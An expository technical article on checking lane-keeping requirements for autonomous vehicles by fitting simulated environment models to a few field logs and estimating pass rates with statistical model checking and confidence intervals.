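# Verifying autonomous-vehicle requirements with many simulated runs built from a few field logs

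## Road tests, simulation and the question being asked

A lane-keeping system is software that steers a car to keep it near the middle of its lane. Before such a system goes into production, an engineer has to show that the car stays within a set distance of the lane centre. The most direct evidence is a real drive with measuring equipment on board, but real drives are slow and expensive, and they expose people to the failures the engineer is trying to find. An engineer who can afford only ten drives learns rather little about how often the car would break the limit over a thousand. Rare harms require far more driving. Showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026).

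Simulation can supply the missing runs, but someone has to build the simulated car and road, and the results are only as good as that model. In *Environment Imitation* (2022), Shin, Shin and Bae proposed building the simulation from the few real drives. They called the method ENVI and developed it further in *Virtual Environment Model Generation for CPS Goal Verification using Imitation Learning* (2024). CPS stands for cyber-physical system, a machine whose software senses and acts on the physical world. Both papers use the lane-keeping engineer as their example.

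### The controller and its loop

At each time step t, lane-keeping software reads the car's distance from the lane centre, dₜ, and sets a steering angle, aₜ. The distance is the *state*, the steering angle is the *action*, and the software is the *controller*. Suppose the car is 12 cm to the right of centre and the controller steers slightly left. A moment later the car may be 9 cm to the right, and the controller uses that new distance to set the next steering angle. A system in which each action affects the next state the controller reads is a *closed loop*.

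The controller is a function π, with aₜ = π(sₜ), and the environment is a function δ, with sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t. The environment here includes everything between the controller's output and its next reading, such as the steering motor, the tyres, the road surface and the sensor. The latest reading may leave out something that matters, such as how fast the car is drifting sideways, so Shin and colleagues let π use the last few states, and δ the last few states and actions.

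A *field log* is the time-stamped record of states and actions from one real run. A *requirement* is a statement that the engineer can check against such a record. In the 2024 version of the example, the requirement is max |dₜ| < ε, meaning that the largest distance from the lane centre during the run must stay below a limit ε. Shin and colleagues suggest taking ε from an industrial standard such as ISO 11270, for which ISO is preparing a replacement, *Intelligent transport systems*. For comparison, *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) reports lane deviations within 0.2 metres for production systems on flat, nearly straight roads with clear markings and good visibility.

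The wording of the requirement can decide the result. In 2022 Shin and colleagues had limited the sum of all the distances instead of the largest one. These two measures can rank the same runs differently. If one very short run has readings of 10, 10, 10 and 10 cm and another has 0, 0, 0 and 30 cm, the first is worse by the sum (40 cm against 30 cm) and the second is worse by the maximum (30 cm against 10 cm). The maximum is the more natural choice for safety, since one large excursion is enough to put a car in the next lane.

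### Why identical runs differ

Two runs of the same car, with the same software, on the same stretch of road can produce different logs. Grip between tyre and road varies from patch to patch, and the sensor adds noise to every reading. Because the car is controlled in a closed loop, each small difference carries into the next steering decision. The logs can therefore differ even if the controller always returns the same action for the same input.

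Tests of full-size production cars have also found that an individual car can respond differently to identical conditions. For *Developing a Standardized Performance Evaluation of Vehicles with Automated Driving Features*, researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute put seven cars from model years 2015 to 2018 through scripted situations on closed tracks, with three repeats of each trial. When the driver's hands left the wheel, some cars gave their warning after a consistent interval, while in others the interval varied. Some of the variation in the wider set of tests may have come from the human drivers, who could brake or swerve at their discretion. Three repeats can show that outcomes vary but are too few to establish how often each one occurs.

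The engineer therefore needs an answer that describes a population of runs. The result of a single run, or a simple yes or no about the car, is not enough.

### Three forms of verdict

Suppose the limit is 25 cm, and the largest distances from the lane centre in ten real runs were 11, 13, 14, 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 22 and 27 cm. The engineer can ask three different questions about these invented figures.

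| Form of verdict | Question | Answer from the ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | How often does a run meet the requirement? | Nine times in ten, so an estimate of 90% |
| Distribution of margins | By how much does a run meet or miss the limit? | From 14 cm inside it to 2 cm outside, with a median of 8.5 cm inside |
| Pass or fail test | Is a claim fixed in advance true, for example "at least 95% of runs meet the requirement"? | Undecided, because ten runs are too few |

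The *satisfaction probability* is the chance that a run meets the requirement. It is easy to state and compare, but it treats a run that peaked at 24 cm the same as one that peaked at 11 cm. The distribution of margins preserves this difference, so it can reveal a controller that passes every run but only by a very small margin. A statistical test discards most of the detail and produces a decision, and the engineer must choose the claim and the tolerable risk of error beforehand.

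Regulators mostly want a pass-or-fail decision, and they often base it on very few runs. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, included a lane-keeping test in its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* of December 2024. The car travels at 72.4 km/h and approaches a lane line at five sideways speeds, with various line types and on both sides. It may go at most 0.3 metres past the line. The car gets one trial in each condition and must pass all 50. NHTSA (2025) has since postponed the start of the programme changes from model year 2026 to 2027.

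A rule of this kind is strict, but the result on any one day still depends partly on luck. If a car had a 99% chance of passing each condition, independently of the others, it would pass all 50 only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). A car with a 99.9% chance per condition would pass all 50 about 95% of the time.

Practice on repeated runs has varied. For its lane-departure warning test, NHTSA (2013) required five valid runs per condition. Carmakers later asked for repeated runs in the separate rule on automatic emergency braking, with a pass on five out of seven to allow for variability. NHTSA refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, holding that a requirement without repeat attempts was practicable and met the need for safety. It also accepted that real-world driving contains variability that a standard cannot test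 efficiently. The choice affects a car's chance of passing. A car that avoids contact in 90% of runs has a 90% chance of passing a single trial and a 97% chance of passing at least five out of seven.

### What a confidence interval adds

The 90% in the table came from ten runs, and another ten might have given 70% or 100%. A *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range, computed from the data by a method guaranteed to capture the true value at a stated rate over many repeated studies, usually 95%. For nine successes in ten independent runs, the standard exact method gives an interval from roughly 55% to just under 100%. The test in the table stays undecided because the data are consistent with a success rate far below the claimed 95% and also with one above it.

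Even if a controller meets the requirement in all ten runs, the confidence interval for its success rate reaches down to 69%, because a controller that succeeds only 70% of the time has nearly a 3% chance of ten successes in a row. With 900 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval shrinks to about 88% to 92%, and the engineer can reject the claim that the controller succeeds 95% of the time. But 1,000 real runs of every software version would be too expensive. Shin and colleagues note that statistical model checking, which estimates or tests this success rate from sampled runs with a stated bound on the chance of error, may need thousands of runs.

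### Record, fit, simulate

ENVI turns a few real runs into thousands of simulated ones in three steps. First, the engineer drives the real car a small number of times, *n*, and keeps the field logs. Next, a learning algorithm fits an *environment model* to the logs. This model is a function that computes the next state from recent states and actions. The algorithm uses *imitation learning*, which trains a model to reproduce recorded behaviour, usually a skilled human's or robot's, but here the environment's. Finally, the unchanged controller drives in the model, repeatedly receiving a simulated distance and returning a steering angle until the run ends. The engineer repeats this *N* times and computes the verdict from the simulated runs.

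Shin and colleagues define the task as finding the environment function that makes the verdict in simulation differ as little as possible from the verdict in reality, for the same controller and requirement. The model does not have to reproduce any particular real run, which would be hopeless because real runs differ from one another. An environment model could therefore be crude in many respects and still be adequate, provided it reproduced the largest distances accurately.

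The two sample sizes affect different errors. Let p_real be the probability that the requirement is satisfied in the real environment, and p_sim the same probability in the environment model. Simulated runs are easy to produce, so N can grow until the estimate is very close to p_sim. The remaining difference between the estimate and p_sim is *sampling error*. The difference between p_sim and p_real is *model error*, which does not shrink as N grows. If the 1,000 runs above came from a simulator, the interval from 88% to 92% would be an interval for p_sim. If the model gave the road slightly too much grip, another 99,000 runs would narrow the interval to a fraction of a percentage point around p_sim, without bringing p_sim any closer to p_real.

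A simulator that makes driving easier than it really is creates false confidence, as Lambertenghi and colleagues put it, while one that makes it harder raises false alarms, so engineers look for faults that the real car does not have.

### Physics simulators and log replay

The older way to obtain an environment is to build it by hand. Webots and Gazebo, two physics-based simulators, compute motion from a description that the engineer supplies, including details such as wheel size and the distance between the axles. Shin and colleagues argue that few software engineers know enough physics to make this description accurate, so the simulated results can differ greatly from the field results. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that established driving simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and can differ from reality too. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes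 that images from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, often look unlike real camera data. This is a problem for controllers that steer by camera. Where the governing principles are well known, however, an engineer can build an accurate environment by hand without waiting for logs, and Shin and colleagues present their method as a complement to this approach.

Log replay avoids the modelling. In its simplest form, it feeds the recorded readings to the controller in order, so the controller's steering cannot affect later readings. If a new lane-keeping controller steers left where the old one held straight, the next recorded distance stays the same. The engineer can compare the two controllers' steering decisions but cannot find out where the car would have gone.

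A milder form lets the tested car move freely and replays only the traffic around it. *DriveMLP* (2026), a study of how to train driving software, uses a simulator like this, where the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. The lack of reaction is deliberate, because training compares the car with the recorded expert drive, and that comparison would lose its meaning if the surrounding traffic behaved differently. *DriveE2E* (2025) replays traffic for evaluation and lists realism and repeatability among the benefits, with the drawback that the traffic does not react to the tested car.

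How much realism replay loses depends on how far the tested car departs from the recorded one. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that replay is as close to real traffic as a simulator can get if the car repeats the recorded path exactly. They then examined 2,636 scenarios in which the car took a different but physically feasible path while the other vehicles followed the log. In 83.46% of them, the car and at least one replayed vehicle collided. This shows how badly replay can fail once a controller departs from the recorded path, but the figure is not an estimate for ordinary driving, because the researchers selected scenarios and paths that would force the traffic to react.

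A fitted environment model responds to every action, as a physics simulator does, and takes its numbers from recordings, as replay does. Fitting it to recordings creates two weaknesses, accumulated error and limited coverage. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) describes learned traffic simulators as accurate over short horizons but prone to accumulating error over long runs, where each output becomes part of the next input. *Point as Skeleton* observes that driving scenes reconstructed from logs are most reliable near the recorded path, and a fitted lane-keeping model has a similar limit. If the car in the logs never strayed more than 20 cm from the lane centre, the model has no recorded basis for predicting what happens at 30 cm, where the car would violate a 25 cm limit.

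## How an environment model is fitted to a few field logs

Shin and colleagues describe the controller and its environment with a single *interaction model*, M = (S, A, π, δ, σ₀). S is the set of states that the sensors can report, and A is the set of actions. The functions π and δ represent the controller and the environment, and σ₀ is the short history that starts a run. The model is based on the Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. ENVI relaxes that condition by letting both functions depend on the last *l* steps, so σ₀ holds the first *l* pairs of states and actions.

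The real environment δ_r gives one interaction model, M_r, and the fitted environment δ_v gives another, M_v. They share the same controller and the same kind of opening history. With φ for the requirement and ψ(M, φ) for the verdict from many runs of M, matching the real verdict means finding the δ_v that minimises

|ψ(M_r, φ) − ψ(M_v, φ)|.

When the verdict is a satisfaction probability, this quantity is the model error, |p_real − p_sim|. No algorithm can minimise it directly, because the engineer does not know ψ(M_r, φ). Training therefore uses substitute objectives that can be computed from the logs, such as accurate prediction of the next state. Training does not use the requirement φ, so a model can do well on the substitute objective and still get the largest distance from the lane centre wrong.

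The 2024 version of ENVI divides the recording, fitting and simulating into five stages:

1. Collect field logs and set some aside for validation.
2. Choose the structure of the environment model, including *l*.
3. Train the model on the remaining logs, saving a copy after each pass.
4. Use the held-out logs to select the best copy.
5. Run the controller in the selected model *N* times and compute the verdict.

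The method assumes that nothing outside the loop interferes. If a gust of wind pushes the car during a recorded run, the training treats the push as part of how the environment responds to steering.

### Cutting a log into training pairs

Suppose a short log has seven readings. The distances from the lane centre are 12, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 cm, and the steering angles are −2.4, −1.8, −1.4, −1.0, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 degrees, where negative means left. With *l* = 3, a window three steps long slides along the log. Each position gives one input, and the next distance is the target.

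| Input: three pairs of distance and steering angle | Target: next distance |
|---|---|
| (12, −2.4), (9, −1.8), (7, −1.4) | 5 |
| (9, −1.8), (7, −1.4), (5, −1.0) | 4 |
| (7, −1.4), (5, −1.0), (4, −0.8) | 3 |
| (5, −1.0), (4, −0.8), (3, −0.6) | 2 |

A log with 100 readings gives 90 training pairs when *l* = 10, the value Shin and colleagues used. Their robot car recorded 20 readings a second, so a five-second run produced about 100 readings, and 20 such logs would give 1,800 pairs. But these pairs are much less informative than 1,800 separate observations, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten steps and all the pairs from one log come from the same run on the same surface.

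A longer window gives the model more information, such as the car's sideways drift, but slows training and simulation. Shin and colleagues suggest plotting the logs and looking for a repeating pattern, whose length can serve as the window length *l*.

### Single predictions and random ones

The environment model is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. In its *deterministic* form, it outputs one value, the next distance. If the controller is also deterministic, every simulated run from the same σ₀ is identical, so repeating the run adds no information.

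A *nondeterministic* model outputs the mean μ and standard deviation τ of a normal distribution, and a sampler draws the next distance from it. After the last window in the table, the network might output μ = 2.2 cm and τ = 0.5 cm. The sampler might then return 2.6 cm in one run and 1.9 cm in another. The controller steers differently in response, so the two runs diverge. Shin and colleagues used the normal distribution because it best matched the variation in their logs, but engineers can choose another if it suits their own logs better.

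Shin and colleagues point out that a model of this kind can produce varied runs from a single σ₀. However, those runs cover only what follows from that one opening. If real runs start at various distances from the lane centre, the simulated runs need to start at the same range of distances.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest training method is *behaviour cloning* (BC), which is ordinary supervised learning. The network predicts the target for each recorded window, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

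```
give δ_v random weights
repeat for a fixed number of passes:
    for each training log, with inputs X and targets Y:
        Y' = δ_v(X)                  # one prediction per recorded window
        loss_BC = difference between Y' and Y
        adjust δ_v to reduce loss_BC
    save a copy of δ_v
```

The pseudocode does not specify how to measure the difference, which matters for a model that samples. If the loss were the squared gap between the sampled distance and the recorded distance d, its average would be (d − μ)² + τ². Training could always lower this by shrinking τ, so the fitted model would have almost no randomness. *Maximum likelihood* avoids this by choosing the weights that make the recorded data most probable. For a normal distribution, the loss is then ln τ + (d − μ)²/(2τ²), up to a constant, and its average is lowest when μ and τ equal the true mean and spread.

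BC has another weakness, which comes from the controller that produced the logs. In the table above, the steering angle is always −0.2 times the distance, and each distance is three-quarters of the previous one, to the nearest centimetre. Three quite different rules fit this log equally well:

| Rule for the next distance | Effect of steering towards the centre | Result with the recorded controller, a = −0.2d | Result with a controller that steers twice as hard, a = −0.4d |
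|---|---|---|---|
| d + 1.25a | Brings the car back | 0.75d | 0.5d |
| 0.75d | None | 0.75d | 0.75d |
| 0.5d − 1.25a | Pushes the car away | 0.75d | d |

All three rules are accurate for the recorded controller. If the first rule is true but the engineer has fitted the third, a simulation of the controller that steers harder would show the car never returning to the centre.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) shows this failure in a simulated task where a controller pushed a ball towards a target line, more gently as the ball got closer. A model fitted by supervised learning got the effect of the push backwards, predicting that a stronger upward push would leave the ball lower. The paper's remedy is to give extra weight in training to the data on which the model would do worst under other controllers. An engineer can tolerate the error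 when verifying only the controller that made the logs, but not when reusing the environment model for the next software version.

### Adding a discriminator

In BC, every input comes from a log, but in a simulated run most inputs contain the model's own earlier outputs. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains the environment model on such inputs by running it in closed loop with the actual controller. A second network, the *discriminator* ζ, learns to distinguish recorded transitions from simulated ones. At each step, the environment model receives a reward based on how real the discriminator rates the transition.

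```
give δ_v and ζ random weights
repeat for a fixed number of passes:
    for each training log, with inputs X and targets Y:
        Y' = δ_v(X)
        adjust ζ to rate (X, Y) as real and (X, Y') as fake
        x = the first recorded window
        for each remaining step of the log:
            y = δ_v(x)               # simulated next state
            r = ζ(x, y)              # reward for realism
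            a = π(y)                 # the controller reacts
            drop the oldest pair from x and append (y, a)
        adjust δ_v to increase the rewards r
    save a copy of δ_v
```

A sampled state passes through the controller before it affects later rewards, so the optimiser cannot simply trace the error back as it does in BC. Shin and colleagues instead use proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely while limiting how much the model changes in each update. GAIL makes more use of each log than BC because it also trains on simulated sequences, but it is slower and sometimes fails to converge on a good model.

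The third method, *BCGAIL*, trains the discriminator in the same way but adjusts δ_v with both the BC and GAIL losses. The BC loss pulls each prediction towards the recorded value, which speeds up training, while the GAIL loss rewards realistic sequences. BCGAIL with a nondeterministic model gave the most accurate verdicts in the 2024 robot-car experiments.

### How small errors grow

*Compounding error* is the growth of small one-step errors over a closed-loop run. Suppose the model's prediction is off by at most e at each step, and the loop multiplies any existing error by a factor L from one step to the next. After H steps the error can reach

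e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1), for L ≠ 1.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, gives essentially this growth rate for environments where nearby states lead to nearby next states. With e = 0.1 cm and H = 100 steps, the result depends almost entirely on L:

| L | Largest possible error after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.4 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm |
| 1.05 | 261 cm |

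For lane keeping, L depends on the controller as well as the road. A good controller steers back towards the centre, which removes most of any earlier error, whether it came from the road or the model. In the seven-reading log, L is about 0.75. This kind of correction may be why Shin and colleagues, in 2022, saw no sign of compounding error when they extended their robot runs from one second to ten. A controller that overcorrects can have L above 1, and small modelling errors can then become large, so simulation is least reliable for the unstable controllers that the engineer most needs to detect.

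Compounding error remains a problem for much larger learned environments, which robotics researchers call *world models*. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares three by replaying the same recorded robot actions in each. Their predicted images are similar in quality early on, but by step 100 one model's images are badly corrupted in all three long tasks shown. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reduces the growth of error with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. It also uses 100 separately trained models, where earlier work might use five. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several such measures help but none eliminates the problem.

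The most common measure is to simulate only a few steps at a time, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). This works for training a robot, since each short simulation can start from a different recorded state, but not for checking a requirement such as max |dₜ| < ε, which covers the whole run.

### Whether adversarial training limits the growth

The theoretical case for using GAIL on environments comes from Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. They consider a controller that earns a score at every step, and ask how far its expected total in the fitted environment can be from its total in the real one. Scores further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step, so that the effective length of a run is H = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, H is 100 steps. If each score lies between 0 and 1 and the controller is the one that made the logs,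 the bounds are

- behaviour cloning: gap ≤ √2 · H² · √κ₁
- adversarial training: gap ≤ 2√2 · H · √κ₂

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how far the fitted environment is from the real one, and both are zero for a perfect fit. Doubling the run length H quadruples the first bound but only doubles the second. At H = 100, the total score cannot exceed 100, so a bound is informative only if it is below 100. For the first bound, this requires κ₁ below 0.00005, while the second requires only that κ₂ be below 0.125.

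κ₁ and κ₂ measure different things, so the comparison is less one-sided than it appears from these numbers. κ₁ is the average error of one-step predictions from recorded states. κ₂ compares all the transitions that occur when the controller drives in the fitted environment with those that occur in reality, so it already includes any drift that builds up during a run. A small κ₂ is therefore a stronger result than a small κ₁, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will achieve it. The theorem also concerns transitions from closed-loop runs, whereas the discriminator in ENVI's pseudocode learns from one-step predictions on recorded windows.

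Xu and colleagues also tested the idea by fitting models of three simulated locomotion tasks to 20 recorded runs each. The adversarial models predicted the recorded controller's score more accurately in all three tasks. The discriminator has to be strong enough to detect relevant differences, because the model can't be improved using ratings that are all equal. But a more flexible discriminator also needs more data.

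Both bounds gain another term if the engineer tests a different controller from the one in the logs. This term grows with H² under either training method and depends on the largest divergence between the two controllers' action probabilities in any state. That divergence is infinite if both controllers are deterministic and ever choose different actions, so the bounds provide no guarantee for a deterministic controller that has been revised in this way.

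Later results on both methods have weakened the contrast between them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, point out that the linear result for adversarial imitation assumes unlimited data. They studied these algorithms in their original use, imitating an expert's actions, with a finite number of demonstrations. They proved that the error need not grow with run length in tasks where one wrong action leads to a permanently bad state, such as a fall. In the worst case, the error still grows linearly.

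*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs can be independent of run length when it uses maximum likelihood. This requires that the total score of a run is bounded and that the model can represent the true behaviour. A pass-or-fail requirement meets the first condition because each run scores 0 or 1 in total. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gave nearly length-independent guarantees for environment models fitted by maximum likelihood, again with the total score between 0 and 1.

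Two standard facts from probability theory show why a pass-or-fail verdict is a favourable case. Let κ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per step between the real and fitted distributions of the next state, given everything that has happened in the run so far. This divergence is a measure of the difference between two distributions. It adds up over steps, so for a run of T steps with the same controller and the same openings, the divergence between whole runs is Tκ. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most √(Tκ/2). Meeting the requirement is such an event, and so

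|p_real − p_sim| ≤ √(Tκ/2).

For T = 100 and κ = 0.00005, the difference is at most 5 percentage points, and a run four times as long would double that limit. But a handful of logs is not enough to establish that κ is this small.

The bound also requires a model that represents randomness correctly. κ is infinite for a deterministic model of a random environment. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that this mismatch explains learned environments' reputation for compounding error. Theory usually assumes random models fitted by maximum likelihood, while practitioners often train deterministic models on squared error. Squared error can still work if a small change in state has only a small effect on the final score. This condition is easier to meet when the score is the margin to the limit than when it is pass or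 fail, because a difference of a millimetre can change a pass to a fail.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a much more pessimistic result for continuous actions such as steering angles: a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can grow exponentially with run length, even in a stable system. The proof requires that the learner does not know how the system responds to the imitator's outputs. The result does not transfer directly to ENVI, because there the imitator is the environment model and the system that responds to it is the controller, which the engineer has as running software.

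These results make GAIL a reasonable choice when logs are scarce, but they do not show that behaviour cloning must do worse. A likelihood-based loss and a model that represents randomness may matter as much as the discriminator.

### Choosing among the saved models

GAIL can get worse as well as better during training, so the last copy is not necessarily the best. The 2024 experiments used 500 training passes, each of which left a saved model. Shin and colleagues propose three ways to compare the saved models with held-out logs:

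- *One-step loss* uses recorded windows as inputs and measures the error of each next-state prediction.
- *Euclidean distance* starts a closed-loop simulation from the opening of a held-out log, then compares the simulated and recorded states at each time step.
- *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) runs the same simulation but may stretch or compress time to align the two sequences before it adds up the differences.

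One-step loss does not detect compounding error, because every prediction starts from real data. The other two measures do, but the best model on one may not be the best on the other. Suppose a held-out log contains the distances 0, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0 cm. Model A produces 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 0 cm, which is the same swing one step early. Model B produces 2 cm at every step.

| | Largest distance | Euclidean distance from log | DTW distance from log |
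|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 (correct) | 8.0 | 0 |
| Model B | 2 | 7.5 | 16 |

Euclidean distance selects model B, even though the car in model B never swings. For a requirement on the largest distance, DTW selects the better model here. Its tolerance of timing differences would be a drawback for a requirement on how long the car stays near the limit. For example, the sequences 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0, 8, 8, 0 have a DTW distance of zero, although the second car spends twice as long at 8 cm.

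Matching individual logs also favours models with too little randomness. Suppose a real car ends a manoeuvre 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, with equal probability. A perfect model reproduces this distribution, but half the time it ends on the opposite side from the recorded run, so its average squared error is 200 cm². A model that always predicts the centre has an average squared error of 100 cm². Jiang gives a similar counterexample for a loss computed by replaying recorded actions over several steps, in which the true environment scores worse than a false one even with unlimited data.

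Shin and colleagues let engineers add measures specific to the requirement. To avoid the bias, an engineer could compare the distribution of largest distances across all held-out logs with the distribution across simulated runs. This would check the quantity that determines the verdict, although a few logs give only a rough estimate of its distribution.

### Variation within a run and between runs

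The sampler in a nondeterministic model draws new noise at every step, which suits sensor noise and small bumps in the road. Some conditions, such as tyre wear or the overall grip of a wet road, stay the same throughout a run and differ only between runs.

Suppose a car brakes for 100 control steps and, on average, stops at a mark. The road is slick on half of all days, and the car then travels 1 cm further than average in each step. On the other days it travels 1 cm less. Real runs end either 100 cm past the mark or 100 cm short of it, so half of the runs fail a requirement to stop no more than 50 cm past the mark.

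Now suppose the model learns from the pooled logs to add or subtract 1 cm at each step, independently and with equal probability. Its one-step predictions have the right average and spread, but over a run the additions and subtractions mostly cancel. The final position has a standard deviation of only 10 cm, and fewer than one run in a million ends more than 50 cm past the mark. The estimated satisfaction probability is therefore almost 100%, when the true probability is 50%.

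If a disturbance has standard deviation τ at each step, its total over T steps has standard deviation τ√T when it is independent from step to step, but τT when it stays fixed throughout the run. Over 100 steps, the second is ten times the first. A lane-keeping controller uses feedback to correct both brief and persistent errors. This reduces both totals, so the difference may be smaller for lane keeping than in this braking example.

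The history window helps somewhat. In the braking example, two successive positions would show whether the road was slick, and a model with *l* = 2 could carry that information forward. But ten readings at 20 a second cover only half a second. Low grip may show only when the car steers hard, and once that moment has left the window, the model in effect samples the road surface afresh at the next sharp correction.

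A discriminator that compares short windows has the same limitation. Suppose the car is outside the limit for a total of 100 steps across 100 runs of 100 steps each. If those steps are all in one run, 99% of runs meet the requirement, but if each run has one of them, no run does. The share of time outside the limit is 1% in both cases, so a model can reproduce that share and still give the wrong satisfaction probability.

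An engineer could address this by adding a road-condition input to the environment model, drawing its value at the start of each simulated run and holding it fixed throughout. Fitting the distribution of that input requires data from many runs. With *l* = 10, five logs of 100 readings give 450 training pairs, which may be enough to estimate the step-to-step noise, but they contain only five examples of how grip varies from run to run.

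## How many simulated runs a verdict needs

Once the environment model is fitted, each simulated run takes only computing time, and the engineer has to decide how many to make. Statistical model checking uses those runs to reach a verdict about p_sim, the satisfaction probability in the environment model. How close p_sim is to p_real depends on the field logs, and the calculations in this section don't affect it.

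*Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) treats each run as a toss of a biased coin, scored 1 if the run meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. The engineer only needs to be able to run the system, so an opaque neural network is no harder to check than a simple formula. The runs must be independent, with each drawing its starting state and random disturbances afresh from the same distributions. Each run must also reach a verdict in finite time. "Stays within 25 cm for 60 seconds" meets this condition, but "never leaves the lane" needs a time limit.

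Every uncertain input also needs a probability distribution. If the engineer specifies only that the car may start anywhere within 20 cm of the lane centre, and not how likely each starting point is, there is no single p_sim to estimate. Two engineers who sampled the starting distance differently would get different probabilities from the same model. Legay and Delahaye warn that simulation cannot handle open choices of this kind.

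### Fixing the number of runs in advance

Let p̂ be the share of passes in N runs. A standard inequality, which different authors credit to Chernoff, Hoeffding or Okamoto, limits how often p̂ can be far from the truth:

P(|p̂ − p_sim| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

If the engineer accepts an error of ε or more with probability at most δ, setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

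For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, N is 738. For ε = 0.01 and the same δ, N is 18,445, because five times the precision takes 25 times as many runs. Raising the confidence adds far fewer runs. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 at ε = 0.05 only about doubles N, to 1,521.

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) used this bound to estimate how often a neural-network controller keeps a car safe in the CARLA simulator. They note that the formula gives N before the first run, so the engineer can divide the runs among many computers. The same runs can also be used to check several requirements if the engineer divides δ among the requirements. Ten requirements at ε = 0.01, each given a tenth of the 5% δ, take 29,958 runs in total, instead of ten separate batches of 18,445.

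The bound holds for every possible p_sim, and it is wasteful when p_sim is close to 0 or 1, as it should be for a good controller. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the exact probabilities of each number of passes instead. Its lower end is the pass rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which a result no better would have a 2.5% chance. With k passes in N runs, the ends are two quantiles of the beta distribution, which most statistical software can compute:

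[B(δ/2; k, N − k + 1), B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, N − k)].

If every run passes, the upper end is 1. The table compares the two methods for 1,000 runs at 95% confidence.

| Passes in 1,000 runs | Hoeffding interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45.7% to 54.3% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 900 | 85.7% to 94.3% | 88.0% to 91.8% |
| 990 | 94.7% to 100% | 98.2% to 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

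*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends Clopper–Pearson for this reason. To estimate the pass rate to within one percentage point either way, Clopper–Pearson needs 9,701 runs in the worst case, when half of them pass, while the older bound needs 18,445. Fewer runs are enough if the engineer already has good reason to expect a pass rate near 0 or 1. The engineer can use part of δ for a pilot batch and choose N from the result. For example, with δ = 5%, if a pilot using 1% put p_sim above 95%, the main batch would need about 2,100 runs with the remaining 4%.

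### Intervals that miss too often

Budde and colleagues also surveyed the statistical methods that model-checking tools use by default, and many did not achieve the stated confidence. When N was fixed in advance, five of eight tools used a method with a proven guarantee. When the user set a target precision and the tool decided when to stop, only two of ten did, and both used the Hoeffding-type bound, which requires more runs than necessary.

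The textbook normal interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), is a common source of error. If the true pass rate is 99% and the engineer makes 50 runs, there is a 60.5% chance that all 50 pass. The formula then gives an interval of zero width at 100%, which excludes the true rate. The interval's nominal error rate is 5%, but in this case it is wrong more than 60% of the time.

The Wilson interval, a better approximation, has a milder form of the same problem. If the true failure rate is 0.017%, there is about a 16% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs. A single failure gives a Wilson interval that starts just above 0.0176%, so the interval misses the true rate about 16% of the time. Here the interval overstates the failure rate, which is less dangerous than understating it. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson because Wilson intervals can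 miss the true value too often, even though Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider. *SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking probabilistic requirements, still reports Wilson intervals.

### When no run fails

A good controller may pass every run. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of N passes in a row would be (1 − q)^N. The largest failure rate that the data leave open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

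q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

After ten runs without a failure, q is about 26%. (The two-sided interval given earlier for ten passes has a higher upper limit, 31%, because half of its 5% error is assigned to the lower limit.) For larger N, q is close to 3/N, so excluding a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure (the exact number is 2,995).

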